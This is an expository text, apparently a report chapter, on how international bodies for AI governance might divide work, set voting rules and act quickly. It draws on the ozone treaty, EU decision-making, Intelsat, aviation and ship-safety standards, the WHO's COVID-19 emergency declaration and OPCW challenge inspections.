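| **One institution leads** | Financial regulation: more than twenty specialised standard-setters work under the Financial Stability Board. Rules are consistent and states adjust most | Peacekeeping: regional organisations work alongside the UN. Some rules conflict, but the UN limits the damage |
| **No institution leads** | Climate change: dozens of specialised bodies exist. States adjust to a moderate degree, and nobody settles conflicts when they arise | Biodiversity: mandates overlap. States can choose the rules they like and adjust least |

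Both dimensions also have drawbacks. A clear leader makes the system less adaptable, because if the leading body deadlocks, dissatisfied states' only alternative is to create a new institution. Specialised bodies face little competition, so they may drift away from what their members want.

Henning and Pratt compared these predictions with eight groups of institutions that they and their collaborators had studied, and most of the groups fitted. One exception was the financing of the euro crisis, where several institutions did similar work without a leader but states adjusted more than predicted. Henning attributes this to governments making the institutions cooperate. The same project produced both the theory and the case studies, so this is a weaker test than one by outsiders would be.

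The Iran and Syria cases both belong in the top left of the table. In both, inspectors established facts and the Security Council, which everyone recognised as the superior body, decided on penalties. This arrangement produced a single set of demands in the Iran case. The Syria case shows the weakness that Henning and Pratt describe. The Council was deadlocked and the OPCW had no mandate of its own to attribute attacks, so the OPCW's members had to create a new team to do it.

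### The ozone treaty and the climate

Two institutions with different jobs can still work against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners replaced many of these chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues use this as a leading example of contradictory policy.

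In Henning and Pratt's terms, the ozone and climate treaties were differentiated, but neither had authority over the other. Ozone officials could do their job well by promoting HFCs, while the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 listed HFCs among the gases that industrialised countries had to limit. The climate treaty's carbon market also worked against the ozone treaty. It paid factories so much to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making an ozone-depleting refrigerant, that some factories had a reason to make more of the refrigerant.

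Some governments proposed in 2009 that the ozone treaty should phase down HFCs. India and several other countries resisted for years, arguing that gases that did not harm the ozone layer belonged under the climate treaty. The parties adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. (Cihon and colleagues date it to 2015, when the parties agreed to negotiate it.) It took effect in January 2019 and requires developed countries to cut their use of HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Governments took nineteen years from the Kyoto Protocol to agree on a remedy, including seven years after it was formally proposed.

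The dispute over mandates helped states that wanted to delay action on HFCs. Everyone could see that these gases warmed the climate, but those states could say that another body was responsible for dealing with them. The ozone treaty had helped to create the problem, but it was well placed to fix it when it took on the task. Its officials had worked with the same industries for decades, and it had a fund to help developing countries pay for new equipment.

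Something similar could happen with AI. WAICO, the new Chinese-led organisation, lists support for open-source AI among its functions, and poorer countries have good reasons to want models they can download and run themselves. A separate safety body might find that a model is too dangerous to release in that form, since nobody can recall it afterwards. Both bodies would be doing their jobs, so a clear division of labour would not settle which should give way. A founding agreement could require the body that spreads access to ask the safety body before distributing a new model, and give the safety body a fixed number of days to object. The bodies would also need to agree in advance what happens if the safety body does not answer in time.

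## Choosing the voting rule

An international body's founding agreement sets how many members must approve a decision and whether any member has a veto. Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* finds a "bewildering variety" of rules, though most combine a few basic types.

### How common each rule is

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations and sorted them into three types. The table gives the shares that Sommerer and colleagues report from this dataset, and also lists two rules that the dataset does not count separately. The shares add up to 97 per cent.

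| Rule | What a proposal needs | Share of organisations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity or consensus | Every member's vote, or at least no objection | 35% | NATO, OECD |
| Majority | More than half of the votes, or a special majority such as two-thirds | 44% | UN General Assembly |
| Weighted votes | A set share of votes, with more votes for some members | 18% | International Monetary Fund |
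| Vetoes for some members | A majority that includes certain states | Not counted separately | UN Security Council |
| Separate chambers | A majority in each of several groups of states | Not counted separately | Council of the International Seabed Authority |

Each organisation appears once, under the rule its highest body uses for ordinary business. The IAEA therefore counts as a majority organisation, even though its budget needs a two-thirds majority. Gould (2016), who studies the growing use of consensus, notes that Blake and Payton do not code it explicitly, so some of the 44 per cent may seldom hold a vote. Consensus leaves no record of who was reluctant, and Gould argues that democratic governments like this because they can bargain out of public view. In an earlier working paper, Payton argues that the official rule matters even where an organisation adds a consensus procedure, because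 governments bargain knowing that a vote is possible.

*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, by the research group Forethought, finds that small organisations and security organisations tend to require unanimity. Most UN agencies use majorities, and development banks weight votes by contribution. An AI body could resemble any of these, depending on its task. Limiting dangerous systems is a security matter, setting technical standards is typical work for a UN agency, and a joint development project would need large contributions from a few states.

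### The cost of deciding and the risk of losing the vote

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the trade-off between quick decisions and protection from the majority. Raising the threshold lowers the risk of losing a vote but increases the time and concessions needed to reach agreement. The best rule therefore minimizes the sum of the two.

Suppose a council of 15 states considers a proposal from which eight states would each gain 1 and seven would each lose 2. It passes by simple majority, although the group as a whole loses 6. Under a second proposal, fourteen states would each gain 2 and the fifteenth would lose 1. If the rule is unanimity, the fifteenth state can block the proposal and deprive the group of a net gain of 27. The others could pay that state 1 to cover its loss, but it may well ask for 10, and if it succeeds, the other fourteen have a reason to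 try the same thing.

A two-thirds rule would give the better result both times, since the first proposal has only eight votes and the second has fourteen. It would still let ten states impose a heavy burden on five. Governments consider this risk before they join, so states with similar interests can usually accept a lower threshold than rivals can. Large organisations also have a reason to lower the threshold. Hooghe and Marks describe pooling as a response to the difficulty of getting many members to cooperate.

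### What each rule makes impossible to change

The gridlock interval is political scientists' term for the range of existing policies that a voting rule makes impossible to change. *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König, 2000) illustrates it with a council of seven members whose preferred policies lie at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 7 on a scale. We can let the scale measure how strict the rules for AI developers are, and assume that each member votes for any change that brings the policy closer to the one it prefers.

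If a change needs five votes and the existing policy is at 3.5, the council cannot change it, because only four members (4 to 7) want stricter rules and only three want laxer ones. If the existing policy is at 2, members 3 to 7 all want stricter rules, and their five votes are enough.

| Votes needed | Policies the council cannot change | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 (simple majority) | Only 4 | 0 |
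| 5 of 7 | 3 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 to 6 | 4 |
| 7 of 7 (unanimity) | 1 to 7 | 6 |

If n members are numbered from the laxest and a decision needs k votes, the interval runs from the position of member n − k + 1 to that of member k. If the members' views were 50 per cent further apart, each interval would be 50 per cent wider. Unanimity is also sensitive to a single extreme member. If the laxest state moved from 1 to −10, the interval under unanimity would extend to −10, while under the five-vote rule it would stay at 3 to 5.

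The interval matters more for AI than for most subjects because a fixed rule gets weaker as the technology improves. Suppose the council sets a limit on computing power with a strictness of 4. Better algorithms then let developers do more with the same computing power, and the limit's real strictness falls to 2.5. With a five-vote rule, members 3 to 7 can tighten the limit again, but only to just below 3.5, because member 3 prefers 2.5 to anything above 3.5. Under unanimity, members 1 and 2 can block even a partial repair because they prefer the weakened limit to anything stricter. The council could not tighten the limit until its strictness had fallen below 1.

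Consensus therefore protects whatever policy already exists, including the absence of an international limit. Drafters can reverse this effect through the default rule, which determines what happens if the body does not decide. Any one member can end a limit that expires unless all members renew it, or preserve a limit that continues until all of them agree to repeal it.

A second body with a veto can widen the gridlock interval, in a direction that depends on what that body wants. Suppose the council uses the five-vote rule and an expert safety board, whose preferred strictness is 8, must approve every change. The interval grows from 3–5 to 3–8. The board can stop the council from loosening strict rules, but it would let the council tighten lax ones. A board with industry sympathies and a preferred strictness of 0 would instead widen the interval to 0–5 and block almost all tightening.

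### How quickly the chance of agreement falls

Now suppose that 15 members vote on a draft and each has a 60 per cent chance of approving it, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least k votes is the sum of C(15, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(15 − j) for every j from k to 15, where C(15, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of 15. For the veto rule, the table uses the Security Council's threshold of nine votes and requires all five veto-holders to vote in favour. (In the real Council an abstention by a permanent member does not block a resolution.)

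| Rule | 60% chance each, independent | 90% chance each, independent | 60% chance each, in three blocs of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (8 votes) | 79% | Almost 100% | 65% |
| Two-thirds (10 votes) | 40% | 99.8% | 65% |
| Nine votes, including five veto-holders | 7% | 59% | 22% |
| Unanimity (15 votes) | 0.05% | 21% | 22% |

Real governments do not decide independently, because they copy allies, trade favours and react to the same news. The last column shows an extreme case, in which the members vote in three blocs of five and every bloc contains at least one veto-holder. Unanimity is far more likely in this case because it needs only three decisions to align instead of fifteen. A body whose members belong to a few firm alliances may therefore reach consensus more easily than its size suggests, provided no alliance objects on principle.

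Preparation helps most under strict rules. Raising each member's chance of voting yes from 60 to 90 per cent makes unanimity more than 400 times as likely. Even then, a council that required unanimity would have to vote on about five drafts, on average, before one passed. If it met every six months, that would take more than two years, whereas a council with a two-thirds rule would almost always pass a draft at its first meeting.

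### Evidence from the European Union

The European Union is a good place to test these predictions, because the same governments decide under different rules. The European Commission makes a proposal, and ministers from the member states decide on it in the Council. The treaty article on which a proposal is based determines whether the Council needs unanimity or a qualified majority. In the period researchers have studied most, a qualified majority was about five-sevenths of the weighted votes.

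Schulz and König examined 5,183 proposals for binding EU legislation from 1984 to 1994 and measured the time from proposal to decision. The Council had decided 3,708 of them by the end of 1995, and the analysis also included those still pending. The median time was 156 days, though one proposal on tax exemptions took 3,626. After controlling for the subject, the year and the type of law, they estimated that proposals took more than 4.8 times as long under unanimity as under majority voting, and almost four times as long when the European Parliament had a formal role.

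That is a large effect, but much of the Council's business was fairly routine, with agriculture and trade making up more than two-thirds of the proposals. In the raw data, majority voting raised the rate of adoption only during the first 300 days or so. After that, proposals under the two rules passed at about the same rate. Subjects that needed unanimity may also have been more contentious in ways that broad controls for policy area miss.

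Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote* (1999) covers only directives, which set goals that each country must write into its own law. The data include 1,262 directives proposed between 1974 and 1995. From 1974 to 1979, majority voting cut the time to adoption by 74 per cent. After 1979, the reduction was only 13 per cent. Golub attributes this change to Margaret Thatcher, the new British prime minister, whose fight over Britain's budget contributions soured relations across the Council.

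Golub also argued that, contrary to popular belief, the treaty reforms of 1987 and 1992 did not speed up European lawmaking. The reforms extended majority voting, but they usually combined it with a larger role for the Parliament. The first of the new parliamentary procedures lengthened decisions by 147 per cent and the second by 174 per cent, which cancelled the gain from majority voting. A designer who lowers a voting threshold but also gives another body a say may end up with a slower system.

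Schulz and König replied that directives made up less than a fifth of the EU's legislation, so Golub's results might not apply to the rest. For an AI body, directives are probably the better comparison, since they dealt with broader questions and required changes to national law. But both studies found that decisions were faster under majority voting and slower when parliament was involved, and they differ mainly on how much faster or slower.

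In 1966 France insisted that ministers keep talking until everyone agreed whenever a country's very important interests were at stake, and historians have often blamed this "Luxembourg Compromise" for paralysing the Council. At a 1974 summit in Paris, governments renounced making every decision depend on unanimity. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) compared 1,616 proposals from the two years before the summit and the two years after, and found that the summit made no difference to the speed of decisions.

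This null result for the summit does not mean that voting rules are irrelevant. The treaty's majority voting rule had already sped up decisions before 1974 and continued to do so afterwards, so the summit had little to fix. Across all types of law, a proposal that had been pending for three months was about 70 per cent more likely to pass at any given moment if the treaty allowed a majority vote.

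### Why a wider interval should mean a longer wait

In *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*, Häge accepts the findings on speed but not the theory behind them. In the gridlock model, members compare a proposal with the existing policy and vote at once, so the model predicts whether policy will change but not how long the decision will take. To explain delays, Schulz and König assumed that members overcome gridlock through side payments and package deals, which take time to arrange. Häge objects that if these deals are what overcome gridlock, the model should include them, and that fully informed governments could strike them immediately.

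Häge's alternative is a computer simulation in which each negotiator tries to join a group large enough to block a decision, because the others will take a group's views into account only if it can block. With 27 states and a threshold of 20 votes, eight states can block. In each round, negotiators are more likely to give up their position if they are impatient and another group's position is close to theirs, or if the others are about to form a majority without them.

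The simulation predicts that adding members or making them more patient lengthens negotiations, while the spread of their views has only a marginal effect. The prediction about views conflicts with existing studies, which Häge says agree that diverging views slow the EU down. Golub also found no delay from the entry of Greece, Spain and Portugal, which counts against the prediction about size. The criticism of the older theory still seems right. The gridlock interval is useful for identifying which reforms a council can never pass, but it gives only a rough idea of how long the others will take.

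### Evidence from thirty organisations

The EU is unusually rich and close-knit, so Sommerer and colleagues' comparison of 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011 is a useful check. They gave each organisation a pooling score between 0 and 1, and measured long-term performance on an index where 1 means that output has stayed at its earlier level. An increase in pooling from 0.12 to 0.37, the range of the middle half of the sample, was associated with a 0.14 rise in the index. When the Lisbon Treaty raised the EU's pooling score from 0.22 to 0.27, its performance index rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, equivalent to about 120 extra decisions.

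The short-term effect of extending majority voting depended on how much members already used it. Output rose where they used it a good deal, as in the African Union in 2004, and fell where they decided mostly by consensus, as in the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991. Governments may need several years of practice before they trust a rule under which they can be outvoted.

More delegation went with worse performance, although the researchers had expected it to help too, since staff can prepare proposals and supply information. A rise in the delegation score from 0.08 to 0.25 went with a fall in the short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. For the International Whaling Commission in 1991, that would have meant four resolutions instead of six.

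Sommerer and colleagues split delegation into stages to check whether staff had simply taken over decisions from the members. Delegating final decisions had no significant effect, but giving staff more control of the agenda was associated with lower output in the short term. They suggest that staff with their own aims create extra work for governments, which have to monitor them. Delegation appeared to work better in organisations that also gave companies, scientists and campaign groups a large role, perhaps because these outsiders helped monitor the staff.

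Output is a crude measure for such fine distinctions. An organisation can raise its count by splitting one resolution into three, or lower it by putting more into each text. Unanimity probably also does harm by weakening the wording of resolutions, which these figures don't measure. The study compares each organisation with its own past and controls for how similarly its members vote at the UN. But governments may adopt majority voting just as their relations are improving, and better relations would raise output under any rule.

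### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how requiring consensus can slow a negotiation at every stage. These weapons can select and attack targets without a human decision each time. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that campaigners for a landmine ban gave up on in the 1990s. In November 2013, the convention's members first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

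The members then met informally for three years before creating a formal group of government experts in December 2016. The group adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. At a conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the conference agreed only to continue the discussions. In March 2022 Russia objected to the group's agenda, so the delegates had to meet informally.

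Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations in New York. The vote showed that few states were openly opposed, but the Assembly cannot bind the states that build the weapons.

The November 2026 agreement to begin developing rules came thirteen years after the first mandate. The Science Diplomat reports that it gives the experts two years to draft a text. If they take the full two years, the text will be ready fifteen years after the talks began, and states will still have to put it into effect. Meanwhile, armies in Ukraine have used drones that can steer themselves to a target in the last stage of flight.

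The delay came partly from the consensus rule and partly from several major military powers that did not want binding limits. A majority vote could not have made them accept any. The governments that did want limits could have written a separate treaty, as they had for landmines. Most stayed in Geneva because a ban without the leading producers would have covered few of the weapons that worried them. Any text the talks produce will at least have those producers' consent.

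The veto over procedure is harder to defend. A government can fairly claim the right to refuse a legal duty, but it doesn't need a veto over an agenda or a meeting date. If a simple majority could have settled procedure, the experts could have started drafting years earlier, and each state would still have been free to reject the result. Because there was no specific international rule on these weapons, every lost session helped the governments that didn't want one.

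### How Intelsat weighted its votes

Weighted voting can draw in a powerful state that would refuse to join if every member had an equal vote. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought thinks Intelsat could be a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

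Intelsat gave each member votes according to its expected use of the satellites, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. New members could together receive no more than 17 per cent, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could never fall below half. (Forethought puts the initial share at 60.1 per cent, but a 17 per cent reduction would take that to 49.9. The 61 per cent in the agreement's own annex gives 50.6.)

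The United States could therefore block anything, but it could not pass the most important decisions alone.

| Type of decision | Votes needed besides the American share | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | – |
| Fourteen important matters | 12.5% | At least one European country, since Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them |
| Some of those, including budgets, contracts and launches, after 60 days without agreement | 8.5% | Canada, Australia and Japan together, or some of the Europeans |

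The rule in the last row was clever because it let European governments delay a launch contract for 60 days and bargain in that time, but not block it forever if the three other allies sided with Washington. The United States still had to persuade other members. WAICO's council similarly tries for consensus and then falls back on a two-thirds vote. This rule does not need a deadline to be useful, but a deadline makes the threat of a vote more credible.

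Intelsat's members signed the agreement two years after the US Congress authorised the plan, and the system had worldwide coverage by 1969. The founders moved fast partly because they were few and friendly. The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, expecting them to insist on one vote per state. It also promised to renegotiate the terms later. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much it used the system.

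A member's share of the votes can differ from its share of the power. Under a simple majority rule, if three members hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes, any two can pass a decision, so the smallest has as much influence as the others. A member with 52 per cent decides everything alone. Drafters should therefore work out which combinations of members can pass or block a decision before they argue about percentages.

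### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft design based on the model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries that stop training the most advanced models themselves. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote.

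Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model, deploying it or choosing the values it should follow would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. This looks like a strong check, because the American share is 14.7 points short of two-thirds and the other founders have only 15 points between them. The United States would need the votes of nearly all the other founders, or some votes from non-founders.

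The American share of the votes, however, depends on whether the project counts shares without votes in the total. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only the shares that countries hold, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds. The other founders' only protection would then be the second condition, under which six of the nine must agree. Any four founders could block a release, whatever shares they held. Counting states as well as shares is therefore a more dependable safeguard than counting shares alone.

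A vote also matters little if one member controls the computers. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, so the draft gives all the founders' leaders access to switches that can shut the centres down. If technically possible, it would also split the encrypted model among the founders, so that using it would require the consent of two-thirds of them.

Intelsat's members were allies, and the Soviet Union set up a small rival system in 1971. A rival AGI project would be much more dangerous than a rival telephone service. Forethought's draft encourages China to join but does not make it a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. The promise to renegotiate may also be harder to obtain. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has less reason to promise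 to give up votes later.

Weighting votes by contribution also affects who benefits. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, argues that where votes depend on financial contributions, large economies can steer an organisation's resources towards the partners they prefer. It finds no sign of this favouritism in more democratic institutions such as the UN. An AI body that shares out computing power or access to models would face the same risk.

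For these reasons, weighted votes are better suited to a joint project, where members put in money and expect a say over it, than to a regulator. If a safety body weighted votes by computing power, the states whose companies it regulates would control it. Some commodity organisations instead give exporting countries half of the votes and importing countries the other half, and weight votes only within each half. An AI regulator could split votes the same way between states that host leading developers and states that use their systems, so that neither group could write the rules alone.

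### Using different rules for different decisions

A founding agreement can set different voting rules for different kinds of decisions. A simple majority can decide procedural questions, for reasons the Geneva talks illustrate. New legal duties need broad consent, because an AI agreement that drives out the United States or China loses much of its value. For these duties, a body could seek consensus for a fixed period and then vote by a special majority that must include both states that develop advanced AI and states that use it. Emergencies need a separate procedure because members may not be able to meet in time to vote.

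Technical limits differ from other rules because they weaken over time. The council of seven could require five votes to loosen a limit but only four to tighten one. The gridlock interval would then run from 4 to 5 instead of from 3 to 5, and the members could tighten a limit as soon as it became weaker than the middle member prefers. However, a brief majority could adopt a tighter limit that later proves excessive and is hard to reverse. An expiry date on each tightening would reduce this risk.

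A state accused of a breach should not vote on its own case, because under a consensus rule it could veto the finding against itself. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which normally worked by consensus, made an exception for such cases in 1992 and used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia.

Once a body has several voting rules, its members will argue over which one applies. In the 1970s the European Commission based many proposals on farm tariffs on a treaty article that allowed majority voting, and the Council repeatedly switched them to an article that almost always required unanimity. It did so in nine of the ten such cases that Golub and Ovádek found in the two years after the Paris summit. An AI council could similarly relabel a technical update as a new legal duty to restore a veto. The founding agreement should therefore list which decisions fall under each rule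 and let someone other than the council, such as a legal panel with a short deadline, settle doubtful cases.

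## Letting a body act quickly between meetings

Some problems need action before a council's next meeting. A company might release a model that turns out to help people build weapons, or inspectors might hear of an undeclared training run that will finish within days. Drafters can prepare a body for such cases by giving an official temporary powers, letting a decision stand unless enough members object by a deadline, or keeping a panel on call that can meet within hours. Whichever they choose, they have to settle who can stop the action, by what majority and by when.

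| Action | Who takes it | Who can stop it | Deadline for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical amendment to the ship safety treaty | A committee of states, by two-thirds | More than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage | Normally two years, never under one |
| International aviation standard | A council of 36 states, by two-thirds | More than half of all member states | Three months, or longer if the council allows it |
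| International health emergency | The head of the World Health Organization, after hearing experts | Nobody, but the recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed | None |
| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | The head of the OPCW, at any member's request | Three-quarters of a council of 41 states | 12 hours |

### Ship safety rules and the meaning of silence

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) used to update its treaties slowly or not at all. An amendment usually took effect only after two-thirds of a treaty's parties had formally accepted it. According to *Conventions*, IMO's guide to its treaties, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 ship safety treaty six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 governments wrote a new treaty that included them.

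The 1974 treaty introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules. After a committee adopts an amendment, the parties have a fixed period to object. If too few object to block it, the amendment takes effect on a set date for every party except those that objected.

The IMO still uses the older procedure to amend its own founding convention. The legal database i-law gives the dates for two such amendments. *Amendments to the IMO Convention* covers one that made a committee permanent, and *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993* covers one that enlarged the council.

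| Amendment | Procedure | Adopted | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six amendments to the 1960 ship safety treaty | Two-thirds must accept | 1966–1973 | Never |
| A permanent committee | Two-thirds must accept | November 1991 | December 2008 |
| A larger council | Two-thirds must accept | November 1993 | November 2002 |
| Ship and port security, after the attacks of September 2001 | Tacit acceptance | December 2002 | July 2004 |
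| Most technical amendments now | Tacit acceptance | – | 18 to 24 months after adoption |

Tacit acceptance works because most governments have no strong view on most amendments and never get round to replying. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties, and each has a 50 per cent chance of formally accepting an amendment within two years and a 5 per cent chance of objecting. If the treaty requires 100 acceptances, silence has the same effect as refusal, and the amendment has less than one chance in 30,000 of taking effect within that period. If silence counts as acceptance and it takes more than 50 objections to block the amendment, it is practically certain to succeed, even though the governments hold the same opinions.

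The tonnage test protects the states with the most ships on their registers. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, so they would need only a little help from other states to block an amendment. An AI treaty that applied the same test to computing power would probably let the United States block amendments alone.

Even 18 months is too long for AI, since several generations of models would come out in that time. Shipowners need the delay partly because they have to refit their ships, whereas developers can often change software within weeks. An AI body could therefore allow 30 or 60 days for objections. But a small ministry with one AI specialist might not finish reviewing an amendment before it became law.

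### Aviation standards and the right to differ

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a shorter objection period. Under ICAO's 1944 founding treaty, its Council adopts a standard with the votes of 24 of its 36 members and sends it to all 193 member states. The standard takes effect after three months, or later if the Council chooses, unless at least 97 states register their disapproval, which has never happened.

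States that depart from a standard must notify ICAO. If the Council has amended an existing standard, they must do so within 60 days of the amendment's adoption. ICAO then tells the other members, which may refuse entry to aircraft or crews that fall below the minimum standards.

The objection period is only a small part of the time a new standard takes. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014. In November 2015 the Council adopted a standard that requires airlines to track their aircraft every 15 minutes over the oceans, and airlines had to apply it from November 2018. ICAO acted much faster on lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire. On 22 February 2016 the Council banned cargo shipments of them on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect 39 days later. The Council could act this quickly because the ban changed a set of detailed instructions that a standard already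 required states to follow.

Drafters of an AI treaty could use the same layering. The treaty would contain the basic duties, an annex would list the kinds of tests developers must run, and a technical document below the annex would hold the numbers that go out of date fastest.

The right to differ is harder to copy for AI. If a country marks its runways differently, the risk falls mostly on the aircraft that land there, whereas a country that exempts its companies from a limit on dangerous training runs puts everyone at risk. A right to file differences would suit reporting formats or testing methods, but it would defeat the purpose of such a limit.

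### The coronavirus emergency, day by day

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, let one WHO official, the Director-General, declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and recommend non-binding measures such as screening travellers. The Director-General first convenes an emergency committee drawn from a standing list of experts. The country with the outbreak can put its case to the committee but cannot block a declaration.

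WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) gives the times of the committee's first two sittings on the new coronavirus, and WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020) gives the time of the last one.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The WHO's office in China finds a notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia |
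| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | China reports 44 patients |
| 5 January | The WHO publishes its first notice of the outbreak |
| 9 January | China announces that the cause is a new coronavirus |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish its genome, and China reports the first death |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
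| 22 January | The committee meets from 12:00 to 16:30 and is divided |
| 23 January | China closes off Wuhan. The committee meets from 12:00 to 15:10 and is still divided. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, does not declare an emergency |
| 24–27 January | France confirms Europe's first cases, and Germany finds a patient who had not been to China |
| 28 January | Tedros meets President Xi Jinping in Beijing |
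| 29 January | Tedros recalls the committee |
| 30 January | The committee meets from 13:30 to 18:35 and advises a declaration. Tedros declares an emergency that evening |

The three sittings took less than thirteen hours in all, so arranging meetings did not slow the WHO down. The WHO took 22 days to reach the first sitting, mainly because it had little reliable information about how the virus spread. Disagreement about whether the outbreak was serious enough to be declared an emergency then took another eight days. Several experts thought a declaration was too early because the regulations offered only an all-or-nothing choice. Over those eight days, confirmed cases in the WHO's daily reports rose from under 600 to more than 7,800, though some of the increase came from wider testing. ABLE's *WHO declares the new coronavirus outbreak a public health emergency* (2020), a notice from an Indian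 biotechnology association, reports 83 cases in 18 countries outside China on 30 January.

Tedros did not need the committee's agreement to declare an emergency. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox although nine members of another emergency committee opposed it and six supported it. He therefore had the legal power to act fast in January 2020, but he was reluctant to use it without the experts' agreement.

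### What the reviews found and what governments changed

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in May 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting, on 22 January 2020. But it doubted that an earlier declaration alone would have made much difference, because most governments did little even after the WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, and the panel called February a lost month. It wanted the WHO to have the power to investigate outbreaks at short notice, with standing visas for its experts.

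A separate committee that reviewed the health regulations proposed a new alert for events that were worrying but did not yet meet the test for an emergency. The experts who were divided on 22 January could have agreed on such an alert.

In June 2024 governments adopted amendments to the regulations, which took effect in September 2025. The main change to the alarm system was a new, higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. The Director-General declares this too, after hearing the committee. The final text left out the proposed lower level of alert and the power to visit outbreaks at short notice. The amendments may get governments to take the worst cases more seriously, but they do little to prevent a delay like that of January 2020, which arose at the existing emergency threshold.

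An AI body could avoid the all-or-nothing problem by giving its head several steps to choose from. On weak evidence, the head might only warn members and ask the developer for its test results. On stronger evidence, the head could temporarily halt further release, but only the council could make the halt permanent.

### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* gives every member the right to demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory and gives the council the power to stop an inspection. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable.

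1. A state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council at the same time. The Director-General acknowledges it within an hour and checks that it contains the required information.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Preparations continue in the meantime.
3. The Director-General tells the accused state which site the inspectors want to see, at least 12 hours before they land.
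4. The accused state must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. If the two sides still disagree about its boundary 72 hours later, the boundary that the accused state proposed applies.
5. Inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of landing. They then have up to 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more.
6. The council reviews the report. It considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right, in which case the accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

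Stopping an inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all council members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 must vote against the inspection, so members who are absent or undecided in effect help it go ahead. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a report on a workshop of 28 experts, describes a successful block as extremely unlikely. The International Seabed Authority has a similar default in favor of approving mining plans.

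The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, has the opposite rule. At least 30 of its council's 51 members would have to approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request. Suppose 20 members favour an inspection, 15 oppose it and 16 have no instructions from their capitals. The inspection would fail under the test ban rule but go ahead under the chemical weapons rule, which would require 39 votes to block it in a council of that size.

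### Why nobody has requested one

On paper, the OPCW's challenge inspection is one of the strongest inspection powers in any treaty. The OPCW has a permanent inspectorate that can deploy in under 24 hours (International Peace Institute, 2017). Yet no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

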